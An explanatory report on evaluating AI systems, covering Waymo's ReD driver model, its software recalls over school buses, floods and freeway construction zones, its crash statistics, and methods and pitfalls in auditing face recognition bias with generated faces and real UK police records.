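The research behind it is *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, published in Nature Communications by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026). Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology.

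Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that living things act to minimise surprise. In this theory, an agent's expectations include its preferences, so "surprise" covers unwanted events as well as unexpected ones. A driver expects, and prefers, to make progress in their lane without hitting anything. An oncoming car that crosses the centre line makes a collision likely, which conflicts with that expectation, so the driver looks for a plan that will make safe progress likely again.

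ReD repeats the following steps throughout a simulation.

**Perceiving.** The model doesn't receive the other car's position and speed. It gets the angle that the car takes up in the driver's view and the rate at which this angle grows, called looming. For a car of width w at distance d, approaching at relative speed v, the rate is roughly

looming = w × v / d².

If a car 1.8 metres wide is 20 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second, looming is about 0.0225 radians per second. At 60 metres it is 0.0025, a ninth as much. ReD can't detect looming below a set threshold, so it detects a distant car's braking late, as people do.

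The model predicts what the other car will do by generating many possible paths for it. It favours paths that obey the norms of the road, such as staying in lane, because a driver who prepared for every physically possible path would brake for every oncoming car. Once the other car has broken a norm, the model gives more weight to paths that continue to break it.

At each moment the model scores how badly its current plan is likely to turn out and adds the score to a running total. It looks for a new plan only when the total reaches a threshold. This produces a human-like delay between seeing a threat and responding to it.

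**Choosing what to do.** The model compares a limited number of plans and picks the one with the highest value of

pragmatic value + epistemic value.

Plans have higher pragmatic value if they keep the desired speed, stay in the lane, avoid harsh control inputs, leave a safety margin and prevent or at least soften a collision. They have higher epistemic value if they are expected to yield useful information. The model also includes a 0.2-second delay for moving a foot between the pedals.

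In one simulated run, the ReD model is following another car at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind, when the car ahead brakes hard. ReD takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, so it starts to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two situations. For a car ahead braking suddenly, they used published data on human braking. For an oncoming car drifting into the driver's lane, they used a driving simulator study at the University of Leeds. They then kept the same parameters for a third situation, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without yielding. A simulator study in Canada had recorded 26 first responses from people to each of two variants of this situation. The model's median reaction times were generally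 within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. Like the people, the model avoided most collisions when the other car pulled out from a standstill and often crashed when the other car never stopped.

This is good evidence that the model generalises, though only to one new situation. All three situations involved a single other vehicle, which didn't react to the driver. The researchers also programmed the relevant norm separately for each situation. They did not test the model on pedestrians.

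ReD reproduces people's failures as well as their successes. In one version of the Leeds test, the oncoming car headed straight for the driver at a shallow angle, and most human participants crashed. The model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. When Schumann and colleagues let it compare ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 51.6%. In the Canadian test, the model avoided every crash once they removed the delay from accumulating surprise, but it then matched human behavior less closely.

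Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a "careful and competent" human driver. In some situations that is a low bar, since a robotaxi could crash in four out of five runs and still match it. The benchmark is still useful for separating crashes that a person would have avoided from those that almost nobody would. Whether a machine with faster reactions should have to do better than a person is a policy question that can't be settled by fitting human data closely.

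A car that reacts faster than any person may still have been going too fast, and such comparisons leave that question open. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, Waymo said that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph and hit the child at a much lower speed than an attentive human driver would have. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given that it was close to an elementary school at drop-off time. Waymo says ReD can model this kind of anticipation too, but the three situations in the Nature Communications paper mainly test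 reactions to a conflict that has already begun.

### Three recalls

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA, even if a software update fixes it. Waymo wrote the filings described here, so they give the company's own account of what went wrong.

#### School buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because some of them had driven past stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

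The cause was an interaction between two functions in Waymo's software. One, a long-standing feature, keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The other predicts what other road users intend to do, and a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it works. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. Because the cars had responded to the bus, the filing suggests that the fault was in prediction and planning, not in detecting the bus.

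Waymo's monitoring of its fleet picked up the first known event on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. The Robot Report describes a video that an Atlanta television station aired that month. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the reason. In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause. The company began installing a fix on 5 November, 44 days after the first known event, and finished on 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations, and there had been no collisions.

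The fix makes staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of the way, but it did not end the incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, says it is investigating incidents that include two in Austin, Texas, on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as finding that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix.

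The fix may have had some effect despite that finding. The fault was on the road for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year has passed since, so incidents per mile may well have fallen. The later incidents may also have a different cause, which NHTSA is trying to establish.

#### Flooded lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas (The Next Web, 2026) came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

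In this case, the car's perception worked at least partly, and the main fault was in how the car responded. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, but a car that enters deep water can lose control. The filing covers software going back to March 2022 and, unlike the school bus filing, doesn't trace the problem to a particular release. The car's response to floods may have been inadequate for years before an event exposed it.

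As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes on the day of the event to restrict where and when its cars could operate, but it did not change the driving software. NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to file a description of the actual remedy. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributes the suspension to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas, which suggests that the restrictions had not been tight enough.

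#### Closed freeway lanes

The recall over construction zones covered all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo first filed in June, describes six cars in Phoenix, Arizona, that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. The report also describes seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area that drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way on 18 May.

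Waymo attributes the Phoenix events to a failure to recognise the closures. For the Bay Area events, it says the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. So both perception and planning were at fault, but the filing doesn't specify how many of the seven cars failed in each way. The difference matters because testing with images of cones and signs could reveal a recognition failure, while a wrong priority shows up only when the car has to choose between a construction zone and another hazard.

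Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May, began to update the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. Its amended filing, which NHTSA published in July, describes changes to both recognition and priorities. The cars also slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, and remote staff can do more to help them.

The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department found these incidents followed the corrective actions taken after May.

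Waymo then filed another recall, for 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Waymo has taken its cars off freeways across the country and has no final remedy yet.

A recall filed on the same day concerns people directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. In its August post, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as an example of what its Gemini-trained component helps the car understand, but the car also has to keep following those signals once the officer is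 out of sight.

### The crash record

Waymo also publishes the most detailed comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
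| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. They imply that Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few events, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes with an injury, of which Waymo had 88 compared with an expected 169, possibly because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

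Waymo chose the method, but outsiders can check much of it. Its crash counts come from reports it must submit to NHTSA, and it publishes the list of reports it used. The human rates come from police records in the same areas, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. This correction raises the human rate, and the true share of unreported crashes may vary by city. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy an airbag.

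Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer-reviewed and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) offers some independent support, reporting from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had also put more cars on the road there.

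The human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars entered construction zones, so the comparison offers little evidence about those roads. The events behind the recalls over school buses and closed freeway lanes don't appear in the crash rates because none of them caused a collision. A car could pass a hundred stopped school buses without hitting anybody and still hit a child at the next one. The low crash rate is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets, but it doesn't show that they obey the rules that protect people in rarer situations.

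### Why testing before release missed these faults

The school bus filing provides the clearest evidence about testing. The faulty behaviour first appeared with the August 2025 release, so Waymo's checks either missed it or didn't prevent the release. According to the filing, the November fix went out only after "successful validation", but more incidents followed. The construction zone fix went to the whole fleet in June, but cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

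In none of the three filings does Waymo mention its simulator, its critic or the Reference Driver, so where the checks failed is a matter of inference. There are several possibilities:

- Waymo may never have tested the situation.
- It may have tested a simulated version that was too easy, for example with a bus whose movements didn't trigger the faulty prediction.
- The simulated car may have misbehaved without the critic objecting.
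- The critic may have objected, and people may have judged the risk acceptable.

The flood case makes the first explanation less obvious. Waymo's world model could generate a flooded street by February 2026, two months before the San Antonio event. But a tester also has to decide that slowing down in front of deep water is not enough. If the critic had been trained to pass any cautious reaction, the car would have passed. The school bus fault came from an update, so a side-by-side test of the old and new versions, like the one Lee and colleagues built for aircraft, could have exposed it. Waymo may already run such tests, but they would have caught the fault only if the scenes included a school bus that triggered the new prediction.

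In its August post, the company concedes that simulations may "smooth over" new situations, and argues that nothing can replace miles driven without a person in the car. This supports close monitoring after release, which did pick up the first school bus event. But the children and construction workers near the cars never agreed to take part in a test.

Waymo could find out which explanation is right by recreating the recorded events in its simulator and running the recalled software through them. If the simulated car stays behind the bus, the simulator omits something that mattered on the road. If the car drives on and the critic scores it well, the problem is in the critic. If the critic flags it, the critic could detect the problem, and the remaining question is whether anybody had run it on such a scene before the release.

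## Testing face recognition with generated faces

An engineer who wants to know why a robotaxi entered a closed lane can rebuild the scene in a simulator and change one thing at a time. Researchers have tried to do the same with generated faces, because it is rarely possible to tell from photographs of real people why a face recognition system makes more errors on one group than on another. For example, if the people in one country have darker skin and its passport offices also have worse lighting, either could explain why the system fails to recognise them more often.

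In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) note that almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits Buolamwini and Gebru used for *Gender Shades* have short hair. A classifier that takes short hair as a sign of a man will misclassify short-haired women, nearly all of whom have darker skin in these portraits. Its error rates will then differ by skin tone even if it ignores skin tone.

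### Changing one attribute

A face generator turns a list of numbers into a portrait, and a small change in the numbers usually changes the face a little. Researchers can generate thousands of faces, ask people to rate the length of the hair, and work out which change in the numbers makes hair longer. Applying that change to a new face's numbers should produce the same person with longer hair. Image editors that follow written instructions, like those the MIT agents use, can also make such edits.

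An audit of a face recognition system then has five steps:

1. Generate a set of faces.
2. Make a copy of each face with one attribute changed.
3. Have people or AI models check that this attribute changed and the rest stayed the same, and discard the failures.
4. Form pairs of images, some of the same generated person and some of different ones, and run the system on them.
5. Compare the error rates with and without the change, at the same threshold.

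The estimated effect is

effect of the attribute = E₁ − E₀,

where E₁ is the error rate on pairs with the attribute and E₀ is the error rate on the matching pairs without it.

In the earlier example of strangers in similar heavy glasses, suppose, with invented numbers, that a system falsely matches 10 of 10,000 pairs of different people. After an image editor puts the same frames on everybody, the system falsely matches 60 of the 10,000. The effect of the glasses is 0.6% − 0.1%, or half a percentage point.

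However, the editor may also have smoothed the skin or redrawn the eyes, making strangers look more alike. A placebo edit can measure this effect. If changing only the colour of the wall behind each person raises the false matches from 10 to 25, the editing itself accounts for 15 extra matches and the frames for about 35. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) used such a control on programs that score image quality. Lightening or darkening the skin in a photograph lowered the scores. For two of the programs, making the same change to everything except the skin lowered the scores by about as much, so the editing itself probably caused most of the drop.

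If people have rated the side effects of an edit, a regression can partly correct for them. Balakrishnan and colleagues model the log odds of an error as

β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where each x is 1 if the face has a certain attribute, such as long hair or a beard, and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β₁ estimates the effect of the first attribute with the others held fixed. This works only if the equation fits the data reasonably well and includes every attribute that matters. It must also leave out anything that the first attribute itself changes. For example, side lighting makes part of a face look darker, so including the darkness of the image would hide some of the effect of the lighting.

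### The 2020 and 2023 studies

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested classifiers that label a face as male or female. They made eight versions of each of 1,000 faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Paid annotators rated each image for these attributes and for age, makeup, facial hair, smiling and how fake it looked. The group used the ratings, rather than the generator's settings, as the correct answers. After removing children and any faces that looked fake or ambiguous, they had 5,335 images. The roughly 520,000 ratings cost 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200 in total, and took about ten hours to collect.

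Two classifiers that the group had trained itself both made the most errors on darker-skinned women when tested on a copy of the parliamentary portraits, as the commercial programs in *Gender Shades* had. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect, while facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all mattered. The portrait results suggest adding darker-skinned women to the training images, whereas the results on generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and more children and teenagers.

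All four researchers were affiliated with Amazon Web Services, which sells face recognition. They did not test any commercial program, so they haven't shown that hair explains the errors reported in *Gender Shades*. Even if it does, the people affected are no better off, because a classifier that relies on hair length will misclassify more darker-skinned women in any population where they wear their hair short more often. Real photographs are better for measuring who is harmed by the errors, and edited faces are more useful for finding what to fix.

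Face recognition is harder to test this way because there is no record of whether two generated pictures show the same person. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, asked people to judge instead. They took 100 generated faces and made six versions of each, one for every combination of race (White, Black or East Asian) and sex. For each of these 600 "people" they made 16 more images, changing the pose, lighting, age or expression one at a time, for a total of 10,200 images. From these they formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and sex.

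Nine annotators judged each pair on a scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The group dropped the two highest and two lowest judgements and averaged the other five. If the average was close enough to "same", the pair counted as one person.

All three research models that Liang and colleagues tested made the fewest errors on White faces. When the pose changed, one model did significantly worse on Black women than on the other groups, and when the age changed, all three did worst on Black men. Changes in lighting affected the groups more evenly, although one model did clearly worse on Black and East Asian women.

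The human judgements are a weak point. Liang and colleagues note that face recognition systems now outperform expert face analysts. If a model and the annotators disagree about a difficult pair, the benchmark counts this as the model's error, and the generated faces have no real identities to check against. People are also better at telling apart faces from their own group, and the researchers could not ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world. However, the annotators' judgements did not differ significantly between the six types of face, which makes a large annotator bias less likely.

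### GANDiff-FR and the effect of lighting

*GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, Fahad and colleagues, August 2025) makes a larger claim about causes. It uses one generator to create faces and a second to change the pose, lighting or expression. The 10,000 images show 200 invented people in each of five groups, with ten images per person. The researchers ran three recognition models at a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons, and measured the true match rate, the share of same-person pairs that a model accepts.

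They put the gap between the best and worst group at 6.3 percentage points for a model called ArcFace and 2.5 points for one called AdaFace. But their own figures for the groups give smaller gaps:

| Model | White | Black | East Asian | South Asian | Hispanic | Largest gap | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 98.2% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| CosFace | 97.8% | 96.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 2.5 | 3.8 |
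| AdaFace | 98.5% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Reaj and colleagues also mention a looser threshold, with one false match in 100 comparisons, but that would normally narrow the gaps. AdaFace does best in both sets of figures. Its gap of 1.3 points is small for groups of 200 people, equivalent to all the images of fewer than three of them. The figures for each group also cover only true matches, while NIST found the largest disparities in false matches.

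Reaj and colleagues attribute 42% of the remaining bias to lighting, on the basis of one equation:

total bias = 0.42 × lighting + 0.31 × pose + 0.27 × expression.

They don't explain how they estimated the three weights, and they give no margins of error. The weights add up to 1, so the equation leaves no room for other causes, such as a shortage of some groups in the training data. It also has no term for combinations, such as side lighting on a turned head. The lighting weight of 0.42 doesn't mean that lighting contributes 42% of the total. If the lighting term were 4 points and the other two were 1 point each, lighting would contribute 1.68 of 2.26 points, or 74%.

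A sounder attribution would measure each group's error rate under both kinds of light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system rejects this share of same-person pairs:

| | Even light | Side light |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2% | 5% |
| Group B | 3% | 10% |
| Gap | 1 point | 5 points |

Side lighting adds 4 points to the gap. If all photographs have side lighting, it accounts for 4 of the 5 points, or 80%. If only one photograph in ten has it, the overall gap is 1.4 points and side lighting accounts for 0.4 of them, or 29%. The share due to side lighting would therefore be very different for a border gate with its own lamps and a phone on a dark street, even with the same recognition model.

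Liang and colleagues found that pose and expression affected their three models more than lighting did. They used different models and a different generator, so both results could be right, but the 42% figure isn't a general finding about face recognition.

The evidence that the GANDiff-FR faces look real is also weaker than it seems. Reaj and colleagues cite a detector that told generated faces from real ones with 98.2% accuracy, which suggests that the generated faces still differ from photographs in ways a neural network can detect.

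### Whether the person survives the edit

If an edit turns a face into somebody else's, a face recognition system is right not to match the edited image to the original. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six image editors on celebrity portraits and evaluated about a million images. Most of the editors were good at changing hair and adding hats or glasses but had trouble turning the head. They made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions, such as changing the hair colour along with the hairstyle.

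The editors made more of these extra changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and to old people. An audit could therefore find more recognition errors in these groups because the editor had altered their faces more. Only 16 people in the portraits with skin tone labels were dark-skinned men, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A placebo edit for each group would help reveal the problem.

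*PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) describes "identity drift", in which a generative editor reshapes a face to fit the instruction, for instance by making it more symmetrical when asked for a professional look. With one commercial cloud editor, the similarity score between the original and edited faces was 0.389. Masking the face during the edit raised it to 0.766. For comparison, *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026), which selects balanced sets of generated faces for audits, uses a threshold of 0.45 with a common recognition model. Scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, but 0.389 is low for two pictures that should show the same person.

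Nair and colleagues measured the loss of identity with a face recognition model, which is practical for a million images. The same approach is partly circular in an audit of face recognition. If the checking model overestimates the similarity between dark-skinned faces, it will accept more edits that change a dark-skinned person's identity, and the audit will count it against the system under test when that system correctly rejects them.

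Human checkers avoid that problem. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), annotators checked whether an editor had changed only the apparent sex of a face. Their guidelines list nine features, including the jawline, brow ridge and hairline. But some of these features also help identify a person, so an edit that changes them all convincingly may well produce a different person.

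### What it means to change race

The same problem arises with race, and Liang and colleagues designed their study to avoid it. They treat the Black and White versions of a face as two people, so they do not test whether a system recognises somebody whose race has changed. Instead, they compare error rates between groups of invented people, all derived from the same 100 starting faces. This keeps the groups more alike in pose, lighting and image quality than they would be in any collection of real photographs.

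Moving a face towards "Black" changes the skin, nose, lips and hair together, so comparing the two faces can't show which change causes the errors. Changing the skin alone would not solve this because, as Xu points out, a change of race also involves hair texture and the shape of the face. Balakrishnan and colleagues define an attribute such as gender by what an onlooker perceives, because a generated face has no gender or ancestry of its own. On that definition, Liang and colleagues showed that three models do worse on faces that people see as Black or East Asian. An engineer can check a system for this pattern but needs narrower edits to the faces to find a remedy.

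*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes only the face in a real photograph and keeps the background, clothing, pose, expression and approximate age. It does this to test whether AI models judge a person's income or education differently by race and gender. The method would help less with testing face recognition, because those systems compare the faces themselves.

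Edits to lighting, pose or glasses have a clearer meaning than edits to race because somebody could photograph the same person both ways. A tester who finds a lighting effect on generated faces can confirm it with volunteers, two lamps and the operator's camera, but nobody can confirm a race effect this way.

### Skewed generators and unreliable labels

The result of a false match test also depends on how similar the generated people look to each other. If a generator was trained on few East Asian faces, it may produce East Asian faces that look too similar. The system under test will then confuse them, and auditors will attribute the generator's bias to the system.

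Many face generators were trained on skewed collections. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues, 2025) reports that CASIA-WebFace, a common source, is 84.5% Caucasian and 2.6% Asian. General image generators are skewed too. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with eight such generators. In six of the eight, more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, a quarter of the share they would have in an unbiased set.

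An auditor can ask a generator for more faces of the missing groups, but this corrects only the number of faces in each group, and the faces may still be too similar. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) prompted Flux.2, a recent generator, for 1,000 faces balanced by age, race and gender. On average, each face had a similarity of about 0.8 to its closest neighbour in the set, high enough that many recognition systems would treat the two as the same person. With the researchers' own generator, which samples identities directly, the average was about 0.25.

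Even with their own generator, Karpukhin and colleagues found unusually similar faces in certain combinations of race and age that were rare in its training data. They removed the lookalikes, which makes sense when building a training set. Removing them in an audit would be a mistake, because pairs of strangers that a recognition model scores as similar are the ones that cause false matches. The group's filters, which included AI models that checked each face against its labels, also made the set less balanced. A measure of age imbalance that is zero for a perfectly even set rose from 0.0001 to 0.12.

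*SteerFace* (Mi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports another flaw in many face generators. These generators use a feature vector from a face recognition model that specifies whom to draw. The vector should describe only the person, but it also carries traces of the lighting, colour and expression in the original photograph, and the generator learns to treat these as part of the identity. When the researchers changed a vector slightly, the generator drew the same person with a visibly different appearance. In an audit that compares people, lighting can therefore vary along with identity even though the auditor meant to keep it fixed.

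To fix this, Mi and colleagues add random noise to each vector during training, in directions that should leave the identity intact, so that the generator can't rely on the traces. Recognition models trained on the generated faces became 1.37% more accurate. That suggests the faces are closer to real ones, but the team did not test whether using them improves audits.

Labeling the faces also introduces errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues had people label the faces they used to learn their edits, because an automatic classifier's biases would affect the results. Liang and colleagues used a classifier for race and gender. The usual classifier is FairFace, which Wei and colleagues found was right about gender in 97% of real photographs, race in 90% and age in 73%.

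These mistakes are more common for some groups than others, whereas random mistakes would make a gap look smaller, as CLIP's wrong labels did for pedestrians. FairFace did so much worse on Indian and Latino faces that Wei and colleagues merged these groups with Middle Eastern faces into "Others". Their 19 human raters also confused these three groups with one another, although they correctly identified White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time. Of the five groups in GANDiff-FR, ArcFace had its lowest true match rates on South Asian and Hispanic faces. If people can't reliably tell from a picture who belongs to these groups, it is unclear what those two rates measure.

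### How well the results carry over to real photographs

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi et al., 2026) tests whether recognition models that rank high on generated faces also rank high on real ones, using 24 models, 12 sets of generated faces and seven sets of real faces. For the two best generated sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, the average rank correlation with the real sets was 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings. This was about as high as the correlation between the real sets themselves. The lowest correlations were for the two sets designed for evaluation, 0.03 for SynMulti-PIE and −0.52 for ControlFace10k. The negative correlation means that a buyer who relied on ControlFace10k would tend to pick the worse models.

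Ranking models with generated faces is easier than measuring a gap between groups. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 1,000, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that false non-match rates on MorphFace and Vec2Face differed from those on real photographs by 11 to 12 percentage points on average. That error is larger than the gaps between groups in GANDiff-FR, which are 1 to 7 points. The error would cancel out in a comparison if it were the same for every group, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues did not compare groups, so their results don't show whether it is.

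Thresholds carry over from generated faces to real ones even less well. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) set thresholds for one small recognition model on generated faces and tested them on real ones. For a false match rate of 0.1%, one generated set gave a threshold of 0.49 and another, SynMulti-PIE, gave 0.64. On real studio portraits, the 0.49 threshold rejected almost no same-person pairs. On real photographs with varied lighting and expressions, the 0.64 threshold rejected 28% of same-person pairs, and a stricter threshold from SynMulti-PIE rejected 68%.

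The cause is again that generated faces of different people look too much alike. Two different people had an average similarity of 0.015 in the real sets, but 0.107 and 0.199 in the generated ones. Even the better threshold was far too strict, producing 0.0007% false matches on the studio portraits instead of the intended 0.1%. An auditor who wants to compare groups at the threshold a system actually uses should therefore get it from the system's operator rather than estimate it from generated faces.

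An effect measured on generated faces can even reverse on real ones. When Xu darkened the skin in generated portraits, one of the image-quality programs gave them higher scores, which looked like a strong bias towards darker skin. On 210 real photographs, the same edit showed a bias towards lighter skin that was less than a sixth as strong. These programs don't recognise faces, but an audit of face recognition would use the same kind of edit.

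Reaj and colleagues report that the disparities on their generated faces match those on three collections of real faces, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. They don't state how many values went into each correlation. If they used one value for each of their five groups, a correlation of 0.85 would not be statistically significant.

Perona, who worked on both the 2020 and the 2023 study, has since helped develop a test that uses real photographs. For *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025), the group searched the web for recent pictures of celebrities and Olympic athletes and sent them to five commercial face recognition services. A search for a name also returns pictures of other people, so the test uses the services' similarity scores to work out which pictures show the right person. Its error estimates agreed with those based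 on labels that took a person 200 hours to make.

Accuracy was lower for Asian women, which partly agrees with Liang and colleagues' results on generated faces with other models. Knott and colleagues conclude that auditors currently need both kinds of test. Their test works only for people with many pictures online, and press photographs of athletes are usually sharper than the camera stills that police search with.

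## Testing a police face search on real records

British police search for suspects among about 19 million custody photographs, which officers take of people held at police stations. An algorithm made by Cognitec compares these photographs, stored in the Police National Database, with pictures from security cameras, phones and social media. In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published a test of this algorithm. The test found that searches for some groups return the wrong people far more often than searches for others. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, ran the test with real photographs and ordinary statistics. It used no generated faces or AI auditor, so the test is a useful comparison for audits that use either.

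### How the laboratory tested the algorithm

For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers built a database of about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. It had roughly 30,000 photographs of each sex in each of three groups: Asian, Black and white. The researchers searched it for 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. The volunteers had posed for mugshots, phone and camera pictures, and selfies in 2022 as part of a test of a different algorithm.

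The laboratory ran two kinds of search. In 3,513 searches, the database held a mugshot of the volunteer. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return the right person. In another 3,914 searches, the laboratory left the volunteer's mugshot out of the database, so any candidate the algorithm returned, meaning a photograph with a similarity score above the threshold, was the wrong person. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return a candidate.

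Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even if the person police are looking for has never been in custody. A threshold allows the search to return nobody.

The volunteers' pictures were easier to match than many police pictures. The faces were in focus and fully visible, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Inspectors later found officers searching with blurred photographs and frames that contained several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*.

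### False matches by group

The table shows how many false candidate lists to expect from 1,000 searches for people who are not in the test database. The last row shows the correct matches lost at each threshold.

| Person searched for | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 116 | 24 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Asian | 437 | 186 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 510 | 237 | 55 | 6 | 0 |
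| Black men | 268 | 62 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women | 716 | 385 | 99 | 12 | 0 |
| All volunteers | 326 | 131 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct matches missed per 1,000 searches for people in the database | 2 | 5 | 10 | 26 | 81 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Among Asian and white volunteers, the difference between women and men was not statistically significant.

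Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match in the test but lost 8% of the correct ones. At that threshold, the algorithm found 98% of Asian volunteers, but only 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a better compromise. Compared with 0.80, it cut the false lists for Black women from 99 to 12 per 1,000 and missed only 16 more correct matches per 1,000.

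*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that at certain settings the system produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The gap is real, but the ratio is unreliable because the rate for white women is only 0.04%, with a standard error just as large, which is what a single false match would produce. One more false match among white women would halve the ratio, and one fewer would make their rate zero and leave the ratio undefined.

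The rate for Black women is based on about 60 false matches, but only 60 women took part. The rate's standard error of 2.6 percentage points is about twice what it would be if every search were independent. This suggests that the false matches were concentrated among some of the women, whose photographs the algorithm repeatedly rated as similar to someone else's.

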